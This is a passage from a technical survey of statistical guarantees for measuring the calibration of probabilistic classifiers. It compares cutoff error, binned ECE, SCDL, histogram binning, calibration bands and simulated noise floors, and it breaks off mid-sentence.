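Since both DKW bands cover every threshold, this holds for all intervals simultaneously, including those that contain their lower endpoint. The sample cutoff error is therefore within 4ε of the true one. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0148 and 4ε is about 0.059. The fourth step gives a tighter bound at low confidences, 2(1 + b)ε, which is at most about 0.033 for any interval within [0, 0.1].

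The bound published by Rossellini and colleagues is

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

For the same n and δ this is about 0.22, nearly four times as large. They proved it with a general method based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs. For intervals this complexity is at most 5/√n, and two steps of the proof each double it, giving the 20. Their bound also covers outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the DKW derivation works only for outcomes that are exactly 0 or 1.

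Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n and differ only in their constants. But to estimate the cutoff error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 350,000 predictions with the DKW bound and about 5 million with the published one. Even the DKW bound is conservative. For a perfectly calibrated model with 10,000 predictions, the range will exceed 0.0125 in only about 5% of samples, while the bound is 0.059.

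A developer can use such a bound to guarantee a low cutoff error for any population. The developer tests a model on held-out data and uses a constant forecast instead if the model fails. This procedure cannot work for true ECE, but Rossellini and colleagues show that it works for cutoff error with any kind of model, including one with continuous confidences. With 10,000 held-out predictions and a target of 0.08, the model passes only if its measured cutoff error is at most 0.021.

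Isotonic regression needs no such check, because Rossellini and colleagues prove that recalibrating with it on n examples gives a cutoff error of at most (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n, which is about 0.35 for 10,000 examples. Using the two DKW bands lowers this bound to 4ε, or 0.059. In the proof, the recalibrated model's error on any interval is at most the sum of two sampling errors, each at most 2ε. One is in the share of cases that fall in an interval and have Y = 1, and the other is in the share of cases that fall in an interval. Platt scaling has no such guarantee because its curve may have the wrong shape.

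### Dividing by mass

The signed error on an interval is not the conditional gap, the difference between mean confidence and outcome frequency inside it. To get the gap, the analyst has to divide by the interval's mass p:

conditional gap ≤ (|signed error in the sample| + 4ε) / p

With 10,000 predictions, the sampling term 4ε/p is about 0.12 for an interval with half the population and 0.59 for one with a tenth. For an interval with 1% of the population it is 5.9, which is useless because no gap can be larger than 1. The analyst also knows p only to within 2ε, or about 0.03, from the DKW band for the confidences, so an interval with 1% of the sample might have almost no mass in the population.

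Reducing the sampling term to 0.05 for an interval with 1% of the population would take about 140 million predictions. Bounds designed for individual regions need far fewer.

The cutoff error, even when known exactly, can be small while the error in a small region is large. In the example with 100 badly overconfident predictions, the cutoff error is 0.0039, the same as the ECE, while the gap among those predictions is 0.39. The bound is uniform because it covers every interval, but on each interval it limits only the error weighted by the share of predictions in that interval.

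### How cutoff error compares with ECE

Rossellini and colleagues place the cutoff error between two other measures:

(distance from calibration)² / 9 ≤ cutoff calibration error ≤ true ECE

The right-hand inequality holds because errors cannot cancel in the true ECE. To prove the left-hand one, we divide the confidence scale into N equal bins and replace each confidence with the real frequency in its bin. The resulting model is calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most the average change in confidence. That change is at most the population binned ECE plus the bin width, 1/N.

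Each bin is an interval, so its mass times its gap is at most the cutoff error. Binned ECE sums these products over N bins, so it is at most N times the cutoff error. The distance is therefore at most N × (cutoff error) + 1/N, and choosing N close to 1/√(cutoff error) completes the proof.

The inequality for binned ECE holds for any M bins that are intervals, whatever their widths:

population binned ECE ≤ M × cutoff calibration error

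A cutoff error of 0.01 thus guarantees a binned ECE of at most 0.15 with 15 bins. This guarantee has to be weak because the bins' errors might alternate in sign. When a model is overconfident at every confidence, however, no errors cancel, and the cutoff error equals the true ECE. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal K times, the crossings divide the confidence scale into K + 1 intervals, and the error keeps the same sign within each. Each interval contributes at most the cutoff error, so the true ECE is at most K + 1 times the cutoff error. For a model that is underconfident below 0.5 and overconfident above it, the true ECE is at most twice the cutoff error.

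Cutoff error can be small when the true ECE is large, if calibration errors alternate in sign between neighbouring confidences. Suppose a model uses 100 equally common confidences between 0.3 and 0.7, and the real frequency is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the stated confidence. The true ECE is 0.2. On any interval, neighbouring errors cancel in pairs, leaving at most one uncancelled confidence, which has a mass of 0.01, so the cutoff error is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. With 1,000 confidences, the cutoff error would be 0.0002 and the true ECE would still be 0.2.

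A smaller gap between the true ECE and the cutoff error can arise without such a contrived pattern. Rossellini and colleagues consider confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a real frequency that rises in equal steps. With ten steps, the frequency is 0.05 for every confidence up to 0.1, 0.15 for those up to 0.2, and so on. The true ECE is 0.025, twenty times the cutoff error of 0.00125.

This insensitivity also makes the cutoff error possible to estimate. The two coin-flip populations that no sample can distinguish have very different true ECEs, but the cutoff error is close to zero in both.

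### What the measures guarantee for decisions

Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast is at least τ, and loses τ for each false alarm and 1 − τ for each missed event. With these losses, acting is worthwhile exactly when the event's probability is at least τ. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, the user might do better by first remapping them, for example by treating every 0.6 as 0.4.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that no remapping of the forecasts can reduce the user's average loss by more than the true ECE. They also prove that no monotone remapping, meaning one that keeps or reverses the order of the forecasts, can reduce this loss by more than twice the cutoff error.

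The reason is that a monotone remapping changes the user's action only on intervals. If it keeps the order, it simply moves the threshold. Suppose it lowers the threshold from τ to t, so that the user now also acts on forecasts between t and τ. The reduction in loss is

E[(Y − τ) · 1{t ≤ f(X) < τ}] ≤ E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{t ≤ f(X) < τ}]

because f(X) is below τ on this interval. The right-hand side is a signed error on one interval, so it is at most the cutoff error. The same argument works for raising the threshold. A remapping that reverses the order can change the action on two intervals, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

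The earlier forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751 show that these limits are almost exact. With those forecasts, a user who acts at 0.75 loses 0.375 on average. Moving the threshold to always or never act would halve this loss. Reversing the order of the forecasts would eliminate it, because the event always follows the lower forecast and never the higher one. The cutoff error is 0.75 × 0.251 ≈ 0.188, so the guarantees limit these two reductions to 0.188 and 0.377, respectively.

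The guarantee does not cover non-monotone remappings. In the example with 100 alternating confidences, a user with a threshold of 0.5 who knew the real frequencies could reduce their average loss by 0.05, although the cutoff error is only 0.002. Rossellini and colleagues consider this an unrealistic standard. Nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, and with continuous confidences the best remapping can be even stranger. A user would also need a lot of data to find such a pattern.

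### Why full guarantees conflict with testing

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that considering only monotone remappings weakens what calibration means for decisions and makes the choice of remappings arbitrary. They want a guarantee in terms of swap regret, the most a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another:

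swap regret = sup E[U(σ(A), Y) − U(A, Y)], over all functions σ from actions to actions

Here A is the user's action and U is its payoff, between 0 and 1. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if users who trust its forecasts have zero swap regret in every decision problem.

A user who trusts the forecasts takes each action on one interval of confidence. Replacing that action with another throughout the interval gains at most twice the cutoff error, so with two actions the swap regret is at most four times the cutoff error. With more actions the limit grows in proportion to their number, a result that Bairaktari and colleagues credit to Roth and Shi. If the action is to state a probability or set an insurance premium, the user may take a different action at every confidence, and the cutoff error no longer gives a useful limit.

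A single example is enough to prove that no calibration measure can satisfy two requirements at once. First, the measure must be at least as large as the swap regret of users who trust the forecasts exactly, for every distribution and every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. Second, for a perfectly calibrated model, its value on a sample must approach zero as the sample grows.

1. Take a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The user's action is to state a probability a, with payoff 1 − (a − Y)².
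2. Draw a sample of any size and treat it as a population of its own. Every confidence in it occurs once, so the user takes a different action in every case.
3. In hindsight, the user could have replaced each stated probability with the outcome, 0 or 1. Since every confidence is at least 1/3 away from its outcome, this gains at least 1/9 per case.
4. The first requirement forces the measure to be at least 1/9 on every sample, so it can't approach zero.

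This result applies to measures computed by treating the sample as the population. It doesn't rule out better estimators, but the proofs described earlier show that no estimator of true ECE is reliable.

Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full guarantee on swap regret but change how users respond to the forecasts. Users round each forecast and then act as if the rounded number were the true probability. Many cases then share the same action, so a remapping can no longer fit each outcome separately. The researchers argue that users fully control the rounding, whereas restricting the remappings requires hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's errors.

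Their measure is the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL). For a grid of multiples of 1/m, it works as follows.

1. Round each confidence at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. With m = 8, a confidence of 0.73 becomes 0.75 with probability 0.84 and 0.625 with probability 0.16.
2. For each grid point j/m, compute its mass πⱼ and the frequency qⱼ of the event there.
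3. For each pair of neighbouring grid points i/m and (i + 1)/m, add up the errors that put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold between them:

   Σ πⱼ · max(qⱼ − (i + 1)/m, 0), over j ≤ i, plus Σ πⱼ · max(i/m − qⱼ, 0), over j > i

4. Take the largest of these sums over i. Call it SCDLₘ.
5. Repeat this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. SCDL is the smallest value of max(SCDLₘ, 1/m).

A coarse grid makes 1/m large, while a fine one can raise SCDLₘ and makes it harder to estimate. The last step balances these effects. If SCDL is 0.03, the matching grid has m = 64, and users who round their forecasts to it in the same way have a swap regret of at most 2 × 0.03 + 2/64 ≈ 0.09, however many actions they have. This bound does not cover users who act on the unrounded forecasts.

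With n predictions, SCDL's estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the same guarantee can have a faster rate. The best previous option, for users who round predictions to the bins, was a binned ECE with about n^(1/3) bins, and its error shrinks only as n^(−1/3). These rates omit constants, and the logarithmic factors are large enough that we can't tell from the rates which measure is more accurate with 10,000 predictions.

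In simulations with 1,000 predictions, SCDL usually varied less from sample to sample than the alternatives. For an almost calibrated model, SCDL's standard deviation was 0.003, compared with 0.012 for the cutoff error and 0.011 for a binned ECE with ten bins. But in the most distorted case, the cutoff error varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.015 compared with 0.034 for SCDL.

Bairaktari and colleagues also compared each measure with swap regret in 200 simulated problems, treating every forecast as a separate action. For logistic regression models, both SCDL and the cutoff error tracked swap regret closely. The team then replaced each forecast p with 1 − p, so that the best correction was often not monotone. The cutoff error was no longer correlated with swap regret. SCDL was still moderately correlated with it, even though the simulated users did not round their forecasts, and ECE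 remained highly correlated.

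## Guarantees for every bin at once

A small cutoff error puts only a weak bound on the conditional gap in a rare region, so an analyst who wants a tighter bound needs enough outcomes from that region. If the regions are bins chosen in advance, an ordinary confidence interval for each bin, corrected for the number of bins, is enough.

### A confidence interval in each bin

Suppose nₖ independent predictions fall in bin k, where the real frequency of the event is πₖ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed accuracy accₖ is likely to be from πₖ:

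P( |accₖ − πₖ| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nₖε²)

If an analyst computes 15 independent intervals and each has a 5% chance of missing the real frequency, at least one misses it in 54% of samples. The usual remedy is to divide the total failure probability δ equally among the B bins. The chance that any interval fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ. The half-width in bin k is then

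εₖ = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2nₖ) )

For 15 bins, 95% overall confidence and a half-width of 0.1, each bin needs 320 predictions. A single bin would need 185, and each of 30 bins would need 355. The requirement grows slowly with the number of bins because that number appears only inside the logarithm.

These figures are for the event frequency, but the conditional gap also depends on the bin's mean confidence, which the analyst must estimate too. In a bin of width 1/15, the errors Y − f(X) have a range of 1 + 1/15, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to them raises the requirement from 320 to 364.

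Of the earlier 100 predictions with confidence 0.99, only 60 came true. If they are the only predictions in one of 15 bins, the corrected interval for their true frequency runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so the model is overconfident there by at least 0.21.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a frequency near 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the highest frequency at which a success count as low as the observed one would still be reasonably likely, and its lower limit is the lowest frequency at which a count as high as the observed one would be. With these intervals, about 220 predictions per bin are enough even at a frequency of 0.5, and fewer are enough near 0 or 1. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each confidence bin of a trained network, with a joint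 guarantee for all the bins.

Gupta and colleagues give a formula that adapts in a similar way. With V̂ₖ as the variance of the outcomes in bin k, the half-width is

√( 2V̂ₖ ln(3B/δ) / nₖ ) + 3 ln(3B/δ) / nₖ

With 15 bins and 95% confidence again, this bound is 0.006 for a bin with 10,000 predictions and an observed frequency of 1%, compared with 0.018 from Hoeffding's inequality. For a bin with 320 predictions and a frequency of 50%, it is 0.17, which is worse than Hoeffding's 0.1.

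All these intervals assume that the analyst does not keep collecting data until the results look good. Gupta and colleagues also provide intervals that remain valid at every sample size at once, so the analyst may stop at any time. These intervals shrink almost as fast as ordinary ones, and Gupta and colleagues describe the added width as small. However, the constants are large, so reaching a half-width of 0.1 in each of 15 bins takes about 3,250 predictions per bin instead of 320.

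### A region with 1% of the predictions

Suppose an analyst wants to know the real frequency to within 0.1 in a region that holds 1% of all predictions. Getting the required 185 cases takes about 18,500 predictions from the whole population on average, or 32,000 with the correction for 15 bins. To have a 95% chance of getting 185 cases, the analyst should collect about 21,000. After computing the confidence for every prediction, the analyst needs to check outcomes only for those inside the region.

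The interval bound derived from two uses of DKW needs about 35 million predictions for the same region. Most of the difference comes from how the two methods depend on the region's mass p. A sample of n predictions contains about np from the region, so direct sampling needs n proportional to 1/(pε²). The DKW bound has the same error allowance for every interval, and dividing that allowance by p makes n proportional to 1/(p²ε²). For p = 0.01, this multiplies the required sample by 100. The derivation also adds four DKW errors, and because the required sample grows with the square of their sum, this multiplies it by another 16.

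A single allowance for all intervals is looser than necessary for those that contain little of the population. In a sample of n predictions, the share that falls in a region with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 predictions, this is 0.005 for a region with half the population and about 0.001 for a region with 1%. Relative-deviation bounds still cover every interval at once, but their allowance shrinks with the interval's probability.

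The newest version is by Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*. Let P(A) be the probability of a set A and Pₙ(A) its share of the sample. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every set A in a given class satisfies

|Pₙ(A) − P(A)| ≤ √( 4Pₙ(A)·L / n ) + 4L/n, where L = ln(3S/δ)

Here S is the shatter coefficient, the largest number of subsets that the class can pick out from 2n points. Intervals can pick out only runs of neighbouring points, so S = n(2n + 1) + 1. With four points, for example, they can pick out 11 of the 16 subsets. S grows only as n², so its logarithm remains small.

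An analyst can bound the frequency in an interval by applying Portier's inequality separately to the share of cases that fall in it and come true and the share that fall in it and don't. Getting a half-width of 0.1 for the region with 1% of the predictions takes about 900,000 predictions this way. The DKW bound is tighter for large regions. With a million predictions, it gives the mass of an interval holding half of them to within 0.003, compared with 0.008 for Portier's inequality.

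Relative-deviation bounds go back to Vapnik, but for years their proofs relied on an unproved fact about the binomial distribution. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, gave full proofs in both directions after two of them had proved the missing fact. Portier's proof does not need that fact, and it reduces a factor of 4 in the failure probability to 3 in one direction and 1 in the other. This barely changes the sample size because the factor is inside a logarithm.

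A simpler method does better for calibration. If we treat the sampled confidences as fixed, only the outcomes are random, and we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to every run of neighbouring predictions. There are (n² + n)/2 runs, so each gets a tiny share of the failure probability. In the example, this method needs 1,330 cases in the region, or about 133,000 predictions in total.

| Method | Regions covered | Predictions needed |
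|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | One, fixed in advance | 18,500 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, corrected | 15 bins, fixed in advance | 32,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for every run | Every interval | 133,000 |
| Relative deviation | Every interval | 900,000 |
| Two uses of DKW | Every interval | 35 million |

An analyst who names the region beforehand therefore needs about a seventh as much data as one who searches for it afterwards.

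### Extreme confidence

A half-width of 0.1 is of little use in a bin where the model's confidence is 99.9%. Suppose a user needs to know that the error rate there is below 0.002, twice the rate that confidence implies. If the true rate were 0.002, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.998ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 1,497. So the user needs about 1,500 cases without an error to show this at the 95% level. More generally, if n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

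One error raises the requirement to about 2,400 cases, and two errors raise it to about 3,150. If the bin is one of 15 and the analyst wants 95% confidence in all of them at once, the bin needs about 2,850 cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 375,000 error-free cases even for a single bin.

A good model can easily fail this test. If its error rate is 0.001, as claimed, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 1,500 cases. If only 1% of predictions have such high confidence, collecting 1,500 such cases takes about 150,000 predictions.

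### Why the maximum calibration error is a poor certificate

Noise in one small bin can determine the maximum calibration error (MCE). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 1,000 predictions in each of 14 bins and five predictions, all with confidence 0.5, in a 15th. The accuracy in the 15th bin can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is at least 0.1 and averages 0.19. In a bin with 1,000 predictions, the average gap is at most about 0.013. The five predictions will therefore almost always determine the MCE, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

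Noise can also hide a real error. If five predictions have confidence 0.8 and the real frequency is 0.5, there is a 16% chance that exactly four come true, which makes the measured gap zero.

A reliability diagram of just 92 rain forecasts for Niamey shows the same problem. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan attribute a sharp spike in the ten-bin version to a bin with few forecasts. Ten bins would average about nine forecasts each, which gives a corrected 95% half-width of 0.58.

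A valid certificate adds each bin's half-width to its observed gap before taking the maximum:

largest real gap ≤ maxₖ ( |accₖ − confₖ| + εₖ )

This bound treats the mean confidence in each bin as known. For the bin with five predictions, the half-width is 0.8, so the bound gives almost no information about that bin's calibration. For the house-number network with an MCE of 19.36%, the 15-bin half-width is smaller than the gap only if the bin with that gap held at least 86 predictions. With fewer, this method cannot rule out a true gap of zero.

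### Histogram binning

Recalibration can produce a model that comes with a guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, analyse histogram binning with equal-mass bins:

1. Sort n held-out predictions by confidence and choose B − 1 of them, evenly spaced in this order, as the edges of B bins.
2. Set these edge predictions aside.
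3. In each bin, compute the frequency of the event among the remaining predictions.
4. Whenever the original model gives a confidence in that bin, output this frequency instead.

The difficulty is that the same data determine both the edges and the frequencies, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas solve it with a property of sorted data. Once we know the confidences at two edges, the predictions between them behave like fresh independent draws from that part of the population. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies in each bin, and with probability at least 1 − α every output of the new model is within ε of the real frequency, where

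ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. This holds for any distribution, provided that the method breaks ties between equal confidences at random. With 15 bins and 95% confidence, about 4,800 predictions give an error of at most 0.1 in every bin.

The new model has at most B different outputs, so it meets the earlier requirement for discrete outputs. Its true ECE is also at most ε, because an average error cannot exceed the largest one.

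Gupta and Ramdas distinguish this guarantee from a weaker one for a randomly chosen prediction. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 in 90% of cases and 0.8 in the other 10%, and the real frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. A random prediction is within 0.1 of the real frequency 90% of the time, but an error bound that holds for every prediction can be no smaller than 0.2. In their tests on credit card default data, isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well by the weaker standard but failed the stronger one because of large errors in bins with few predictions.

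Using the same data to set the bin edges and estimate the frequencies greatly reduces the amount of data needed. An earlier analysis by Gupta and colleagues used separate data for each. With ten bins, it required about 17,500 predictions to guarantee that a random prediction is within 0.1 with 90% probability. The new analysis requires 1,500 for the same guarantee and 2,900 for the guarantee that covers every bin.

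The developer still has to choose the number of bins. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 predictions (error at most 0.12), 10 for 5,000 (at most 0.08) and 22 for 20,000 (at most 0.06), each at 90% confidence.

Equal-mass bins can also merge a rare failure with more reliable cases. Suppose the top bin holds the 100 predictions that come true 60% of the time and 900 others that come true 95% of the time. Histogram binning gives all 1,000 a confidence of about 0.915. This is well calibrated for the bin as a whole but overstates the probability by more than 0.3 for the 100 less reliable predictions.

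### Scaling-binning

Histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε² predictions, because it has to learn each of its B outputs from separate data. Kumar and colleagues propose scaling-binning to reduce this:

1. On one part of the held-out data, fit a smooth recalibration function, as in Platt scaling.
2. On a second part, choose B bins that each contain the same number of the function's values.
3. On a third part, compute the average of the function's values in each bin, and use it as the output for that bin.

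Each outcome in a bin is 0 or 1, but the function's values there are usually close together. If they lie between 0.70 and 0.80, their standard deviation is at most 0.05, compared with about 0.43 for outcomes with a frequency of 0.75. The average of the function's values is therefore much more precise than the average outcome.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the method needs on the order of B + 1/ε² predictions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bins and ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 instead of a million, leaving out constants. In their experiments with 100 bins, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet.

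The guarantee is weaker in two ways, however. First, it is relative to the best function in the fitted family:

(calibration error)² ≤ 2 · (smallest calibration error in the family)² + ε²

As with Platt scaling alone, more data may not help if no function in the family has the right shape. Gupta and Ramdas point out that for some distributions every function of this kind is useless. The calibration error here is also a root mean square over all predictions, so the error in one bin can be much larger than the overall error. With ten equal bins, one bin can have a gap of 0.095 when the root-mean-square error is 0.03.

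The better method depends on how much data is available. On the credit card data, scaling-binning was close to the best method with 1,000 predictions for the binning step, while histogram binning was better with 7,000. Gupta and Ramdas explain that scaling-binning benefited from a curve fitted to a larger dataset. Because scaling-binning produces discrete outputs, a developer can also check them on new data with a confidence interval for each bin, without assuming anything about the curve.

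### Bands around the calibration curve

If a model's confidences vary within a bin, a per-bin interval limits only their average error. The bin with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 would pass with any amount of data, because the errors of 0.15 at each confidence cancel out. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error at every confidence by assuming that the calibration curve never decreases.

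If the calibration curve never falls, then in any run of predictions sorted by confidence, the real frequency at the lowest confidence is no higher than the run's average frequency. An upper Clopper–Pearson limit for the run is therefore also an upper limit at that confidence and all lower ones. Similarly, a lower limit for the run is also a lower limit at its highest confidence and all higher ones. The method computes both limits for every run, dividing the failure probability among them, and keeps the tightest limits at each confidence. The resulting band contains the entire calibration curve with 95% probability.

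Each sampled confidence has two distances to the band, one to the upper edge and one to the lower edge. The average of the larger distance at each confidence is an upper bound on the average calibration error at the sampled confidences. This bound applies to the original continuous model, which does not have to be recalibrated first.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues recommend using at least 5,000 observations to compute the bands. In their simulations, the 95% bands contained the curve more than 99.8% of the time whenever the assumption held, which suggests that the method is cautious.

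They tested three models that predict low birth weight on records of one million US births. A classical test rejected perfect calibration for all three, as such tests tend to do in large samples. But the band for the first model contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow where most predictions lay. When this model predicted a 5% risk, the band put the real risk between 4.6% and 6.7%. The third model was miscalibrated for predicted risks below 10%, the range that probably matters most to doctors.

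For the second model, the upper and lower limits crossed at predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%, which showed that its calibration curve falls somewhere. This check can detect broad declines. In simulations, it found a fall of about 0.08 in the middle of the curve 89% of the time with 32,768 observations, but only 16% of the time with 16,384. It cannot detect frequencies that alternate between neighbouring confidences, so passing the check doesn't prove the assumption that the curve never falls.

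*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the approach to outcomes other than yes or no. In French motor insurance data, the band revealed errors in the predicted number of claims, and isotonic recalibration corrected them.

### Unlisted groups and new populations

None of these guarantees covers a group that the analyst has not listed. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to both of the earlier groups, whose real frequencies are 90% and 50%, would pass every test above. If the groups are known, the analyst can treat each combination of group and bin as a separate bin. With 20 groups and 15 bins, each of the 300 combinations needs 470 cases for a half-width of 0.1. But if a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions are spread evenly over the bins, collecting 470 of its cases in each bin takes about 700,000 predictions.

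The guarantees also apply only to the population that supplied the data. Gupta and colleagues extend histogram binning to a new population in which some kinds of input are more common and others less so. They weight each outcome by w(x), the number of times more common its input is in the new population:

frequency in bin k = Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), over the predictions in bin k

If all weights lie between L and U, the error bound is proportional to (U/L)². For example, if older patients are twice as common at a new hospital and younger ones half as common, U/L is 4 and the error bound is 16 times as large. Compensating for this takes 256 times as much data.

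The method also assumes that the probability of the event for any given input stays the same. This assumption would fail if, for example, a new treatment changed patients' outcomes. The developer must also know the weights exactly. If the developer must estimate them, Gupta and colleagues guarantee calibration only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and only if the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

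## Simulations in which the true calibration error is known

A guarantee that holds for every population has to allow for the worst one, so it doesn't show how far off a binned ECE usually is. To find that out, researchers need to compare the estimate with the true error, which nobody knows for a real model, so they invent a population. They choose a distribution for the confidences and a calibration curve, which gives the real frequency of the event at each confidence. These two choices fix the true calibration error. They then draw a sample of predictions and outcomes, compute the estimate, and repeat this many times. The average estimate minus the true error is the estimator's bias.

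### The noise floor

The simplest choice of curve is the diagonal, which makes the model perfectly calibrated. Its true ECE is zero, so any binned ECE above zero is noise. The average of this noise is the noise floor, and a short calculation gives its approximate size:

1. Divide n predictions into M equal-mass bins of n/M predictions each.
2. In a bin where the confidence is about p, chance makes the accuracy vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)·M/n).
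3. This variation is roughly normal. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap in the bin is √(2M/(πn)) · √(p(1 − p)).
4. Average over the bins, which all have the same mass:

noise floor ≈ √(2M/(πn)) · average of √(p(1 − p))

The last factor is 0.5 if every confidence is 0.5, about 0.39 if the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.1 if they are all 0.99. The table uses 0.4.

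| Predictions | 10 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

With 1,000 test cases and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have a binned ECE of about 4% on average.

We can't correct for this by subtracting the floor, because noise adds most to the binned ECE when the model is nearly calibrated and adds less as the real error grows. With 1,000 predictions and 15 bins, making the model overconfident by 0.02 in every bin raises the expected binned ECE only from 0.039 to 0.042. If the model is overconfident by 0.1 in every bin, the expected binned ECE is 0.101, so the noise adds almost nothing.

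An analyst can also simulate the noise in a particular model's binned ECE by keeping the model's confidences, drawing new outcomes with exactly those probabilities, and recomputing the ECE, perhaps 1,000 times. An observed ECE higher than 95% of the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration. The simulation requires no assumption about the calibration curve, since perfect calibration already specifies it.

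### When the bins narrow as the data grow

With a fixed number of bins, the noise floor falls towards zero as data accumulate. An analyst with more data may prefer narrower bins, however, to find errors that wide bins average away. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* proves that the floor then persists if the number of predictions per bin stays bounded over some range of confidence. For squared gaps, the expected value for a perfectly calibrated model approaches

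∫ s(1 − s)/ν(s) ds, with the integral running from 0 to 1

where ν(s) is the number of predictions in the bin that contains the confidence s. With 16 predictions in every bin, this is 1/96, or about 0.0104, however large the whole sample is. (The paper weights bins by width instead of mass, which makes no difference if the confidences are evenly spread.)

For a model with calibration curve r(s), the limit is

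∫ [ (r(s) − s)² + r(s)(1 − r(s))/ν(s) ] ds

The first term is the real error and the second is noise. If the real gap is 0.03 everywhere, the first term is 0.0009, less than a tenth of the floor.

The paper tests this on synthetic data with 16 predictions per bin, averaging over nine datasets at each sample size. The binned errors made it very hard to tell calibrated data from miscalibrated data, and more data did not help. The maximum and range of the cumulative differences, which need no bins, fell rapidly towards zero for the calibrated data and stayed level for the miscalibrated data. In one miscalibrated dataset of 32,768 predictions, the range was 0.023, about ten times its noise scale σ and far too large to be chance.

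This comparison is hard on binned ECE, because few analysts would divide 32,768 predictions into 2,048 bins.

### Data modelled on real networks

Roelofs and colleagues wanted to know how large the bias is for realistic models. They started from the published outputs of ten image classifiers, which covered four network designs and three collections of images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each classifier, they recorded the confidence in the top answer and whether that answer was right. They then built an artificial version of it:

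1. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the confidences.
2. Fit several simple regression curves to the outcomes and keep the one preferred by the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. All the candidate curves were monotone.
3. Compute the true calibration error from the two fitted curves.
4. Draw 1,000 artificial test sets of each size, compute each estimator on them, and subtract the true error from the average.

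They measured root-mean-square error throughout. To check that the artificial classifiers resembled the originals, they compared the binned errors of the real and simulated outputs and judged them to be close. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the real figure was 6.7% and the simulated one 8.4%. The largest difference was 3.4 percentage points, for a CIFAR-100 network with a real figure of 23.1%.

One experiment kept the confidences fitted to ResNet-110 but made the model perfectly calibrated. It drew a million test sets of 200 predictions and measured each with 15 equal-width bins. The binned error was systematically well above zero. In further simulations, the estimate for a calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 predictions. With 200 predictions, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

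For miscalibrated models, too few bins made the estimate too low, and too many made it too high. The number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. The variance did not clearly depend on the number of bins.

Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator in the study. The difference was largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most confidences are close to 1. The beta distribution fitted to ResNet-110's confidences has a mean of 0.98, so nearly all the model's predictions fall in the top equal-width bin. The lower bins contain only a few predictions, which makes their estimated gaps between confidence and accuracy very noisy. Equal-mass bins helped less on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out.

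Another simulation measured how often an analyst accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect miscalibration. The confidences were evenly spread, and the true frequency at confidence c was c raised to some power. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

The same noise affects training methods that minimise calibration error directly, because they estimate it from one small batch at a time. With 15 equal-mass bins and a batch of 128, the formula above gives a floor of about 0.11. Roelofs and colleagues warn against training on naive estimates from batches of fewer than about 1,000 examples.

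### Two estimators with less bias

One way to reduce the bias is to estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. This is simplest for squared gaps. If the real frequency in a bin is π, the expected squared gap is the real squared gap plus π(1 − π)/nₖ, the variance of the observed accuracy. The debiased estimator, which goes back to two 2012 papers on weather and climate forecasts, replaces this variance with an estimate from the data:

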